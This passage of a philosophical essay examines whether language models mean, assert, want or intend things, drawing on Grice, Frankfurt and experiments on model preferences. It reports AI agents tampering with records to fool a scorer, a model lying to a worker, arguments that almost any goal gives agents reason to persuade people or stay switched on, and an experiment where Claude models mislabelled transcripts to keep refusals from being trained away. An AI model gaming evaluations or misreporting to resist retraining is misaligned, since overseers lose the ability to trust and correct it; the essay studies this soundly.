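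The Hugging Face case offers newer evidence. Hundreds of agents took part, and deceiving the scorer was their own idea. But tampering with a record is like planting Smith's handkerchief. It causes a false belief only if nobody notices the attempt, so it doesn't meet Grice's second condition. A lie such as GPT-4's excuse is different, because the excuse could work only if the worker took it as an explanation. One agent's message urging another to take part, and telling it that it had already failed, is also closer to what Grice had in mind. If the sender wanted the other agent to believe this because the sender had said so, then the sender meant something by the message.

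### Whether people meet the standard

The philosopher Attah argues that critics of language models rely on strong Gricean assumptions about language, and that evidence about people has shown these assumptions to be false. Without them, Attah sees no good reason to think that models lack communicative intentions.

Grice's conditions have many apparent exceptions. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo was in 1815 isn't trying to make the examiner believe it, and someone who writes in a diary may have no audience. Grice replied that the student wants the examiner to believe that the student knows the date. Others treat such cases as extended uses of language that depend on more typical ones. But each answer makes the theory more complicated, and speakers don't seem to reason in such complex ways about one another's minds when they say that the coffee is ready.

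Small children are also a problem for the view that meaning something requires a sophisticated understanding of minds. Most three-year-olds fail tests like the one about Alice's photo, but they obviously tell people things. A defender of Grice can say that these children have a simpler grasp of what others know and want, but then a model might need only a simpler grasp too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one weaker version of the theory, in which speakers must address their hearers openly but needn't intend this openness to be the hearers' reason for responding.

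These examples show that Grice's conditions are too strict for some utterances, but not that models mean anything. The student would meet all three conditions when telling a friend the date of Waterloo, but it is still unclear whether a chatbot ever does. Gvoždiak (2025) argues that Gricean theories rely on assumptions specific to humans and don't suit systems that work by prediction. If so, we need another account of what it would mean for a model to mean something.

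A few speech acts don't require any particular intention. A poker player who says "check" on her turn has checked, even if she meant to bet. A model could presumably check too, if the other players let it play. Warning someone about warfarin seems different, because no rule of a game or ceremony makes particular words count as a warning.

### What assertion requires, and speaking for a company

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two other requirements, at least for assertion. The system's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. They think a model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement. Post-training for correctness may give its output this function, but they think the model will still fail the second. Almotahari also denies that chatbots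 can assert anything, arguing instead that they lack respect for the people they talk to.

The first requirement fits the view that training can give a model's inner states the function of tracking facts. Whether a model meets the second depends on whether it has anything to lose. An agent that could reach its goal only if people kept trusting it might meet both.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider whether a person can assert something through an AI system. This works well in some cases, such as when a hospital's pharmacists write a set of warnings and software chooses which one to show a patient. The hospital has then warned the patient, just as it does with the label on a bottle. But a general chatbot writes new sentences, and perhaps nobody at the company has thought about the combination of drugs in question. Even if the company intends users to believe whatever its chatbot says about medicines,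 it doesn't thereby intend to tell this user that ibuprofen is dangerous for her.

Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that we must attribute the speech to the chatbot itself if we want to make sense of talking to it. A user who asks "How likely is that?" expects the chatbot to explain its own warning. Löhr would therefore rather broaden our idea of responsibility than deny that chatbots speak. But we may need to treat a chatbot as a speaker to use it, even if it isn't one, just as readers of a novel must treat its narrator as someone who saw the events.

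Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, which resembles assertion but is less demanding. Tiehen suggests that proto-assertion might mean expressing a belief without intending to affect anyone's mind. A chatbot that believed two drugs were dangerous together could then proto-assert it without having any goal involving the user.

### The chat game

Frankish tries to give models the benefit of the doubt by adopting Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires make its behaviour predictable. He asked ChatGPT a series of questions about the novelist Balzac's marriage. It said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and that he wasn't in Rome that day. When Frankish asked where Sally, whose favourite author was Balzac, should go to see where her favourite author was married, it answered Berdychiv. He thinks nobody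 could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

A belief alone doesn't explain why anyone speaks, though. People say things because they want to inform, comfort or persuade someone. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. Frankish thinks models have no needs that informing people could satisfy, so it seems wrong to say they want to communicate. But if they don't, they seem to have no reason to say anything, and attributing beliefs to them doesn't explain their answers.

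His solution is that they want to play a game. The player of the "chat game" receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively by human standards, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A chess computer makes moves because it wants to play chess, and a chatbot writes that Balzac married in Berdychiv because this is a good move. On this view, the chatbot that writes about warfarin believes that the combination is dangerous, but it isn't warning, asserting or advising. Its only illocutionary act is making moves in the game.

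We could try to explain human conversation in the same way. Frankish replies that people's words are connected to everything else they do. The pharmacist who warns a customer may also refuse to sell her the tablets, and a desire to play the chat game wouldn't explain that. This was a reasonable way to distinguish people from the chatbots of 2024, which did little except write. It works less well for agents, which also change files, run programs and spend money. If an agent told a user that a file was dangerous and then stopped her program from opening it, we would have the same kind of reason to attribute to the agent a desire beyond playing the chat game.

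Frankish's view can also be tested. A player of the chat game has finished once it has written a good reply, so it shouldn't matter to the player whether anyone reads it. Researchers could let an agent check whether its warning had arrived. If the agent regularly noticed that a message had failed and, without being told to, found another way to reach the user, the chat game would no longer be the best explanation. If it did nothing, that would support Frankish's view.

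Frankish's appeal to needs is also open to question. He attributes a desire to a chess computer, which has no needs, because this helps predict its moves. By the same standard, a language model's desire to inform users would count as real if it predicted more than its desire to play does.

### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

When a chatbot invents a source or a fact, people usually call it a hallucination. In the 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that this word is misleading because it suggests the chatbot is trying to perceive the world and failing. They don't think the chatbot is lying either. They use the word "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt distinguished a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is, from a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it.

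Frankfurt also makes a stronger claim about the bullshitter, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*: "what he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". A student who hasn't done the reading, for example, may not care whether her claims about the book are true, but she wants the class to think she is reporting what she read. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that the paper calls anything produced without regard for the truth soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing.

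Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. They suggest more tentatively that it may also produce hard bullshit, if we can attribute intentions to it because its makers designed it to seem concerned with truth.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to the paper, objects to applying Frankfurt's partly moral category to a language model. Calling a person a bullshitter criticises her for not caring about the truth when she could have. If a chatbot can't care about anything, it is indifferent to the truth only as a broken clock is. The charge of soft bullshit may still be a useful warning to readers, but we learn little from it about whether the chatbot means what it says.

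The charge also depends on how developers trained the model. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that developers design models to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. This describes pretraining fairly well. But if post-training rewards accurate answers and penalises invented ones, the truth affects what the model goes on to write, even if nothing in the model cares about it. This is why Butlin and Viebahn allow that such a model's sentences may have the function of describing the world.

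Hard bullshit requires a real intention to mislead, which a company's design alone can't supply. A manufacturer might make a plastic plant look alive, but the plant isn't trying to fool anyone. The Hugging Face agents are better candidates for hard bullshit than the ChatGPT of 2024. They altered records to make it look as though they had solved the problems properly, and so misrepresented what they were doing, which is Frankfurt's mark of the bullshitter. But they took care to hide the truth about their methods, so they weren't indifferent to it, and in that respect they were more like liars.

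## What it would take for a model to want something

Philosophers disagree about what wanting is, and their theories have different implications for language models. People who lie usually want something they would lose by being honest, so when an agent tampers with its records to fool a scorer, it is natural to assume that it wants to pass. Whether it does depends on which theory of wanting is right.

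### Three theories of desire

The simplest theory is that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Interpretationists hold a version of this view. It is the easiest theory for a model to satisfy. Under this theory, a chatbot wants a user not to confront her friend if it reliably does what it expects will keep her from doing so.

The philosopher Warren Quinn thought this left something out. He imagined a man, Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios. Radioman doesn't do it to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. He uses his beliefs about where the switches are, but he doesn't seem to have any reason to turn the radios on.

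Perhaps he lacks any attraction to what he is doing. On some theories, wanting something means feeling drawn to it or having it seem good. A cake can seem good to a man who believes he shouldn't eat it, just as two lines can seem unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. If this seeming has to be a conscious experience, a model that isn't conscious wants nothing, however hard it works for an outcome. If it only has to be a state that presents an outcome as good and pushes the system towards it, a model could have such a state, and researchers could look for it.

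In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder connects desire with learning instead. When something turns out better than expected, the brain's reward system sends a signal that strengthens whatever led to it. Schroeder argues that wanting something consists of your brain treating it as a reward in this sense. Pursuing it and enjoying it are normal effects of the desire, not the desire itself. A football fan can therefore want his team to win even if he can't do anything to help them.

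On Schroeder's theory, language models may lack desires even though developers also train them with rewards. The reward usually comes from separate software, which scores the output and adjusts the weights, and the network itself may have no state that represents what earned the score. We could count the scoring software as part of the system, but a company doesn't normally keep it running inside the chatbot it releases, and the chatbot's weights no longer change. On Schroeder's theory, the released chatbot would then want nothing, even if the larger system had wanted something during training. Someone could reply that the dispositions the rewards produced are still there, but that reply relies on the simplest theory instead of Schroeder's.

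### Acting for a goal without desiring it

A system might act for the sake of a goal without having desires. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, counts a system as an agent if it has learned to choose outputs partly for their instrumental value, meaning what they make possible later. He contrasts AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, with systems that learn to play video games. AlexNet's training supplied the right label for each photograph, and its answer had no effect on which photograph came next, so it couldn't learn to give one answer to set up another. A game-playing system can learn to make a move that scores no points itself but makes it possible to score later.

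One way to train such a system is Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a chatbot trained in this way gets a vague question. It can answer at once for a reward of 4, or ask what the user means, which brings no immediate reward and starts with an estimated value of 0. If the best answer after asking has an estimated value of 10, and γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 0, or 9. The estimate for asking goes up, and after enough repetitions it passes 4. The chatbot then asks because the user's reply will make a larger reward possible.

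By Butlin's standard, a model that has only been through pretraining isn't an agent, because its predictions never affected the text it saw next. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he later counted chatbots trained on people's ratings as agents, but noted that this training scores replies to single prompts. A chatbot trained this way can therefore learn to choose its early words to set up later ones, but it doesn't learn to write a reply to influence what the user does next. That is a good reason to doubt that such chatbots try to influence people, but it doesn't apply to K2-Horizon, whose developers trained it in whole conversations with a simulated user and rewarded the outcome.

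Butlin's definition depends on a system's history as well as its behaviour. He accepts that if developers trained a model to copy everything an agent did, the copy would behave the same way but wouldn't be an agent. So nobody can tell whether a chatbot is an agent in his sense just by talking to it.

He thinks desire also requires that the system use its goals in practical reasoning, and that it acquired them through a process that tends to make them fit together. The slides illustrate this with Smallville, a virtual town in which Park and colleagues placed 25 characters in 2023. For each character, software repeatedly sent a language model the character's biography, goals and memories, and prompted it for the character's next action. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions.

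Butlin agrees that the Smallville characters are agents but doubts that they have desires. Their designers chose their goals, and the software let the characters reflect on their memories but not on their goals. A person who wanted to have a party every night and also do well at work would get tired and might come to want fewer parties, whereas a Smallville character would keep both goals until someone edited them.

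Butlin's second condition may only describe mature human desires, though. A newborn wants milk without having learned to want it or reconciled that desire with any others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that agents like those in Smallville plausibly have desires already, because they meet most leading theories' conditions. Cases like Radioman are the best reason to require more than those theories do. But Radioman might lack integration between his urge to turn on radios and his other goals, or he might lack any sense that turning them on is worthwhile, and a model might have one without the other.

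We could also avoid a single verdict. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, grades agency on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system seeks out certain states in many situations and keeps doing so when something interferes.
- **Autonomy.** It starts acting without a prompt, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
- **Efficacy.** It affects the world without someone else carrying out its suggestions.
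- **Planning.** It makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- **Intentionality.** It acts for reasons, which it can reflect on and revise.

A chatbot that waits for a question and can only write text scores low on autonomy and efficacy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, acted directly on other computers and continued for days. But a low score isn't always evidence against desire. Dung notes that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has little efficacy in this sense, yet she obviously wants things.

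### What a thumbs-up teaches

A trained model's goal is something the model itself acts to bring about, and it may differ from the goal of training, which is whatever the developers reward. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing network to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the far end.

The two kinds of goal are easy to confuse. Dung suggests that the best way to predict a large pretrained model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But a model with that goal should steer conversations towards dull topics, where the next word is easy to guess. Pretraining doesn't reward such steering, because the model's output doesn't affect the text it has to predict.

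Suppose developers train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it becomes warm, encouraging and usually right. It might want approval. It might want users to do well, and get good ratings because users tend to like good help. Or it might want nothing and just have habits that earned good ratings. In most conversations, its replies would be the same in all three cases.

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or from habit. In outcome devaluation experiments, researchers make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat it and then making the rat ill. They then return the lever, without any food. If the rat presses much less, it was pressing to get the food, and if it carries on as before, it was pressing from habit. Dung regards such experiments as evidence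 of whether a system chooses actions by the value of their outcomes.

The same idea suggests how the three chatbots would differ:

| Situation | Wants approval | Wants users to do well | Has only habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user hopes for praise of a business plan that will ruin her | Praises it | Explains the problem | Does what usually earned good ratings for similar plans |
| The chatbot learns that nobody will rate the conversation | Stops trying to please | Carries on helping | Carries on as before |
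| The chatbot can edit the record of its ratings | Turns bad ratings into good ones | Has no reason to touch them | Probably ignores the record |
| A user asking for a recipe mentions that she has stopped taking her heart medicine | Raises it only if she seems likely to welcome it | Raises it | Gives the recipe, unless training covered similar cases |

No single situation is enough to show what the chatbot wants. If it behaves the same way after being told that nobody will rate it, it could be acting from habit, or it could want users to do well. It might also not believe what it was told. We could explain almost any reply afterwards as a habit, so the most useful situations are unlike anything in training. Even then, a very broad habit of noticing what would help someone and doing it would be hard to distinguish from a desire to help, at least for those who accept the simplest theory of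 desire.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, hold that models use statistical inference where human judgment uses emotion, motivation and goals. They describe a model's writing as a random walk from one token to the next. But this doesn't rule out a goal, because if training had made the probabilities shift towards whatever would please the particular user, the walk would keep leading to approval even though each step was partly random.

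### Whose want would it be?

Suppose tests showed that a chatbot's replies were aimed at keeping the user from confronting her friend. The aim could belong to the network, the character the network is playing, the single conversation, or the company behind the chatbot.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is playing a character. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user gives up, asks what it was, and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, because it had never settled on one. On this account, when a chatbot says "I'm worried you'll regret it", the worry belongs to the assistant character, much as Iago's hatred of Othello belongs to Iago and not to the actor.

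A want can do harm even if it is only part of a role. An actor playing Iago doesn't ruin anybody, but a network playing a vengeful character could send real emails if it had access to an email account. The actor also has wants of his own, such as getting paid, while a network may have none. Researchers could test this by having a network play characters with very different aims. If it steered users towards the same outcome whichever character it played, the want would more plausibly belong to the network.

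Chalmers argued in 2025 that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to something like a thread, a single running conversation that may move between computers. This helps explain how one chatbot can pursue opposite goals. For example, two neighbours arguing about a fence might separately ask the same chatbot for help. In one conversation it tries to get the fence moved, and in the other it tries to keep the fence where it is. If the wants belonged to the network, it would have to want both outcomes, but each thread could want just one. A thread's wants would normally end with the conversation, unless a memory file carried them into the next.

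The desire could also belong to a business. If a gym tells its chatbot to talk members out of cancelling, the gym wants them to stay, but the chatbot may want nothing. To rule out puppets, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that something has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. As *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains, a marionette fails this test because the puppeteer has each movement in mind. The gym's chatbot passes because nobody at the gym has its particular sentences in mind. But passing doesn't show that it wants anything, since a sign that displays slogans at random would pass too.

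*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, but whose goals are still grounded in human design and use. The term fits the gym's chatbot well if it only does what the gym asked, but less well if, to keep members, it starts inventing discounts the gym never wanted.

### Goals of its own

The philosopher Tom Cochrane makes the origin of goals decisive for having a mind at all. His argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) goes roughly like this:

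1. All mental states are about something.
2. To perceive or think about something is to do something, namely to try to pick out part of the world.
3. So a mental state is a task that something performs to achieve a goal.
4. So nothing has mental states unless it has goals of its own.
5. The goals that drive AI agents come from the people who program and instruct them.
6. So AI agents have no mental states.

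If this is right, a system with no goals of its own couldn't understand anything, so answering the question about motives also settles the question about understanding. Cochrane accepts that agents form complex and unexpected sub-goals, but thinks these mean nothing apart from human aims. In football, running past a defender is a sub-goal only because the player is trying to score. He thinks living things can generate their own goals because their minds develop out of the processes that keep them alive.

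The second step is doubtful because some mental states may not be tasks. An embarrassing memory that comes back on the bus is about something, but nobody set out to have it. The fifth step depends on what makes a goal someone's own. A goal can be a person's own because it started with her, or because she now holds it and acts on it, as an employee may with a task her manager chose. The Hugging Face agents' plan to fool the scorer also went against what the people who set their task wanted from the test.

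Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, agrees that current AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people want. But Shea thinks that being alive is not itself what matters, and that AI systems could come to have purposes of their own. Shea already sees "tiny hints" of this. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea also argues that a system needs some unity of purpose to be an agent. The network behind a chatbot that helps both sides in the argument about the fence might fail this requirement, though each conversation could meet it.

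### A formal test of intention

Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test of intention that doesn't depend on where a goal came from. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been assured anyway. Suppose it chose action a over action b. It intended outcome O by choosing a if guaranteeing O would have made b at least as good:

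EU(b, with O guaranteed) ≥ EU(a)

EU stands for expected utility, or how good the system can expect the result to be by its own standard.

Suppose a user is thinking of confronting a friend, and a chatbot writes "I'm worried you'll regret it" when it could have given a plain answer. The warning would make the user hold back, and the plain answer wouldn't. If the chatbot values the user holding back at 10 and writing the warning at −1, the warning is worth 9 in total and the plain answer 0. If the friend had gone abroad, the user couldn't confront her whatever the chatbot wrote. The plain answer would then be worth 10 and the warning still 9, so the chatbot would have no reason to add the warning. By this test, the chatbot intended the user to hold back.

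The warning might also upset the user. If she were going to be upset anyway, the plain answer would still be at 0, because she would still confront her friend. Upsetting her is therefore an unintended side effect. But if the chatbot wrote the warning because it sounds caring and earns a thumbs-up, it would write the warning even if the user were going to hold back anyway. It would then intend to get her approval, not to influence what she did about her friend.

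Researchers can't read these values directly from a chatbot, so they have to change the situation and compare what it writes. But telling the chatbot that the friend is abroad also changes the text it is continuing. People rarely warn each other against things they can't do, so a chatbot that only imitated people might drop the warning too. A better comparison would add a detail that makes the outcome certain but wouldn't normally change how people write about it.

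The test also attributes intentions to too many things unless we apply it only to agents. A thermostat turns the heating off if sunshine has already warmed the room, so by this test it would seem to intend the warmth. Butlin's requirement excludes the thermostat because it never learned to choose its outputs based on their effects. Even for an agent, the test shows only what it is trying to bring about, not whether the outcome attracts it or whether it is like Radioman, who turns on radios without being attracted to them.

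### Why almost any goal could lead to influencing people

A system might have a reason to influence people even if it had no interest in them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. People control most of those means, so the argument extends naturally to influencing people:

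1. A system has a goal, and people can help it, get in its way or switch it off.
2. It can predict roughly how its words will affect what they do.
3. It chooses its words partly on the basis of these predictions.
4. So it has a reason to influence people whenever that would help it reach its goal.

For example, an agent's goal might be to finish translating a novel by Friday. If the client says on Wednesday that he may cancel the job, the agent has a reason to talk him out of cancelling, even if the agent doesn't care about him or about novels.

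Language models may be especially good at the prediction that the second step requires. Butlin points out that a model trained on human dialogue might predict well how a user would respond to a given reply. To act on such predictions, it would also need to evaluate the ways the conversation could go and choose its replies accordingly. Pretraining doesn't reward choosing replies this way, but training on the outcomes of whole conversations could.

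*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the claim that highly intelligent agents will pursue it. Knowing your colleagues' passwords might help with many of your plans, but you probably don't try to find them out. Similarly, a translating agent might value honesty more than finishing the novel, or never think of persuading the client. A very limited goal, such as answering the current question, also gives a system little reason to influence anyone.

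Others doubt that models keep a goal for long enough. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to treating language model agents as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals, because these agents inherit the faults of their underlying models, such as making things up. An agent that lost track of the novel halfway through would have no reason to plead with the client. But a goal that lasts until Friday is enough for the argument, and the Hugging Face agents kept theirs for days.

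Training models on longer tasks may also make their goals more persistent. In the debate over *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one side argues that the world is too complicated for anyone to plan a long task fully in advance, so a system that finishes such tasks must keep finding ways around obstacles, which looks a lot like wanting to finish. The other side replies that a system can achieve long-term goals even if its core components don't want to, as corporations do. That may be true of the components, but it wouldn't reassure the client, because a company can run a persuasive advertising campaign even if nobody working on it cares whether it succeeds.

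Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the idea is too vague to make real predictions, and that its best interpretation predicts the behaviour of AI systems poorly. Arepo also criticises its use to explain the Hugging Face case. The agents may have tried to fool the scorer simply because training had strengthened habits of cheating, although their attempts do look like a means to an end. To test the instrumental argument, researchers would need to take an agent that had never been rewarded in training for persuading anyone, and give it a goal it could reach only by persuading someone.

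## Experiments on whether outcomes matter to models

If a model wants an outcome, its actions should depend on whether they would bring that outcome about. Researchers can ask a model what it wants, but its answer may only repeat the kind of thing people say. They can learn more by changing what the model's actions lead to and seeing whether it acts differently.

### Asking models how motivated they are

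In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation to do each of 1,305 tasks, from 0 to 100. The tasks ranged from writing a mystery story to counting to a billion. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when a model rated the same tasks twice (1 would be a perfect match). Models tended to rate coding tasks high and repetitive tasks low.

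The models carried out the tasks in separate conversations, and GPT-4o scored the results. The scores correlated at 0.33 with the ratings the models gave beforehand, and at 0.41 with the ratings they gave afterwards, when they could see their own answers. Even the higher correlation means that the ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in scores.

Some of this correlation may come from ability. The list included 169 physical tasks, which the models couldn't do, and 70 that they ought to refuse. When models explained their lowest ratings, they often used words like "capable", "physical" and "illegal". If a model rates an impossible task low and then does it badly, its rating predicted the failure, but the cause was inability rather than a lack of motivation.

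Nahum and colleagues also gave the models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of about 12 points higher than the other. This shows that models' ratings agree with their choices, but not that they would work harder on what they chose, because the researchers stopped the output as soon as the model had chosen.

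Finally, the researchers added a sentence or two before the tasks to encourage or discourage the models. The averages for all five models were:

| Text before the task | Reported motivation (0–100) | How often models chose the task over another | Judged performance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 50% | 5.41 |
| A promise of $1,000 | 82.4 | 81% | 5.22 |
| A threat of punishment | 87.4 | 62% | 4.87 |
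| "Too difficult for you", so no point trying hard | 68.1 | 13% | 5.16 |
| The task is meaningless | 55.5 | Not tested | 5.00 |

Reported motivation and choices changed much as they would in people, but performance didn't. Threatening models with punishment raised their reported motivation by 12 points but lowered their performance more than calling the task meaningless did. None of the eight encouraging prompts raised average performance, though a few helped particular models. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, without claiming that it exists as an inner state. Their results support this conclusion for what models say and choose, but much less for how well they perform.

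The models date from 2024, and one of them, GPT-4o, was also the judge. One simple explanation for the ratings is that models learn from text in which people constantly describe what they enjoy and dread. The models gave high ratings for their motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do. Their ratings correlated at 0.47 with how motivated survey participants thought a typical person would be. They also correlated at 0.39 with what other participants expected of an AI system, so the models weren't only imitating ordinary human enthusiasm.

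### Whether a model's preferences fit together

A model could rate tasks consistently and still have preferences that contradict one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. If a model preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, its preferences formed a cycle, and no ranking could describe them. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed cycles.

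The researchers then fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ turns the result into a probability. If the two outcomes have the same average value, the model should choose each half the time. If x's average value is 1 higher than y's and the variances add up to 1, it should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fitted larger models' choices better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in them.

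One weakness is that the models had to answer "A" or "B" even if they had no preference. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would look exactly indifferent between the outcomes when it was ignoring them.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges the assumption that each model's choices come from a single ranking plus some noise. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 60 per cent. With a single ranking and the same amount of noise for every item, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Seven models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit.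 It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, but it can't produce a cycle like this either.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time it answers. Assuming several rankings often predicted choices better than assuming a single one. But it took nearly five rankings to account for one small model's answers about which American cities have more people. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the extra rankings can't all be sets of values. All seven models were fairly small, and *Utility Engineering* found that consistency increases with size, so the two papers' results may be compatible.

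### Offering models what they prefer

Consistent answers to questions about preferences don't show that the preferences motivate anything. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers first ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the choices that had been set aside for testing. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Other models compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

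The writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than a competition with no stated prize. But the models were able to do better. When Zhou and Ackerman told them that the competition was important and they had to do well, their writing beat their ordinary work 77 per cent of the time. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped.

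A person who wanted to save 1,000 lives would presumably try harder. The models may not have believed an essay could save anyone, but they also had no reason to believe the competition was real, and they still responded to urging. On the simplest theory of desire, this is evidence that the models didn't want the outcomes they ranked highly.

The models did do worse when winning a competition would fund something harmful. Their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for a competition that had no stated prize. But Zhou and Ackerman used causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, rather than causes that each model had ranked low, so this doesn't show that a model's own ranking affects its work.

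*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between preferences and performance in five leading models. The models ranked 72 potential donation recipients, and in separate conversations their advice about where to donate matched these rankings almost perfectly. This isn't very surprising, because asking which recipient a user should choose is close to asking which one the model prefers. The models also refused to give advice more often when they ranked the recipients low, which is more interesting because nobody had asked them to express a preference that way.

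The models' performance depended much less on who would benefit. On a reading test, two models did slightly better when correct answers would help a recipient they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required the models to act as agents. Models also gave less weight to a partner's payoff in strategic games than their answers to one-off questions suggested, according to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026).

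### Changing what an answer leads to

The best evidence that consequences can matter to models comes from an experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues), which Anthropic published in July 2026. The researchers gave models 18 transcripts in which a version of Claude refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions were to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and the others were to help run a system for spying on citizens. The model only had to say whether the Claude in the transcript had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

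In the standard version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A truthful answer would therefore help train away refusals that the model might approve of. In the reversed version, the prompt said that developers would instead discourage the behaviour in transcripts labelled "compliant". The transcripts and their correct labels were the same in both versions.

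Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time in the standard version and 16.7 per cent in the reversed one. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent. When no consequence was stated, Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8 per cent of the time, often because the models reasoned that refusing a bad instruction counted as following a higher rule. But this ambiguity was the same in all three versions, so it can't explain the difference between them. The comparison resembles the formal test of intention because it tests whether the model would still act the same way if its action no longer served the outcome.

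Lynch and colleagues also let the models decline to choose a label, and Claude models usually did. But in the standard version, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 26.7 per cent. When the researchers reversed the consequence, no Claude model gave the wrong label more than 3.3 per cent of the time. Because the models could decline, they did not need to give a wrong label to avoid taking part.

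Other companies' models gave far fewer wrong labels in the standard version with no option to decline: 11.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2 per cent for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4 per cent for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more reliable judges, because Lynch and colleagues say they chose transcripts about things Claude models tend to care about and didn't look as hard for cases that might lead the others to mislabel.

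*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that consequences can influence models from several companies. The experiment had models estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. In other conversations, the bet was reversed. The most strongly affected models, including Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave estimates that helped the good cause about nine times out of ten. GPT-5.6 did so about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no influence.

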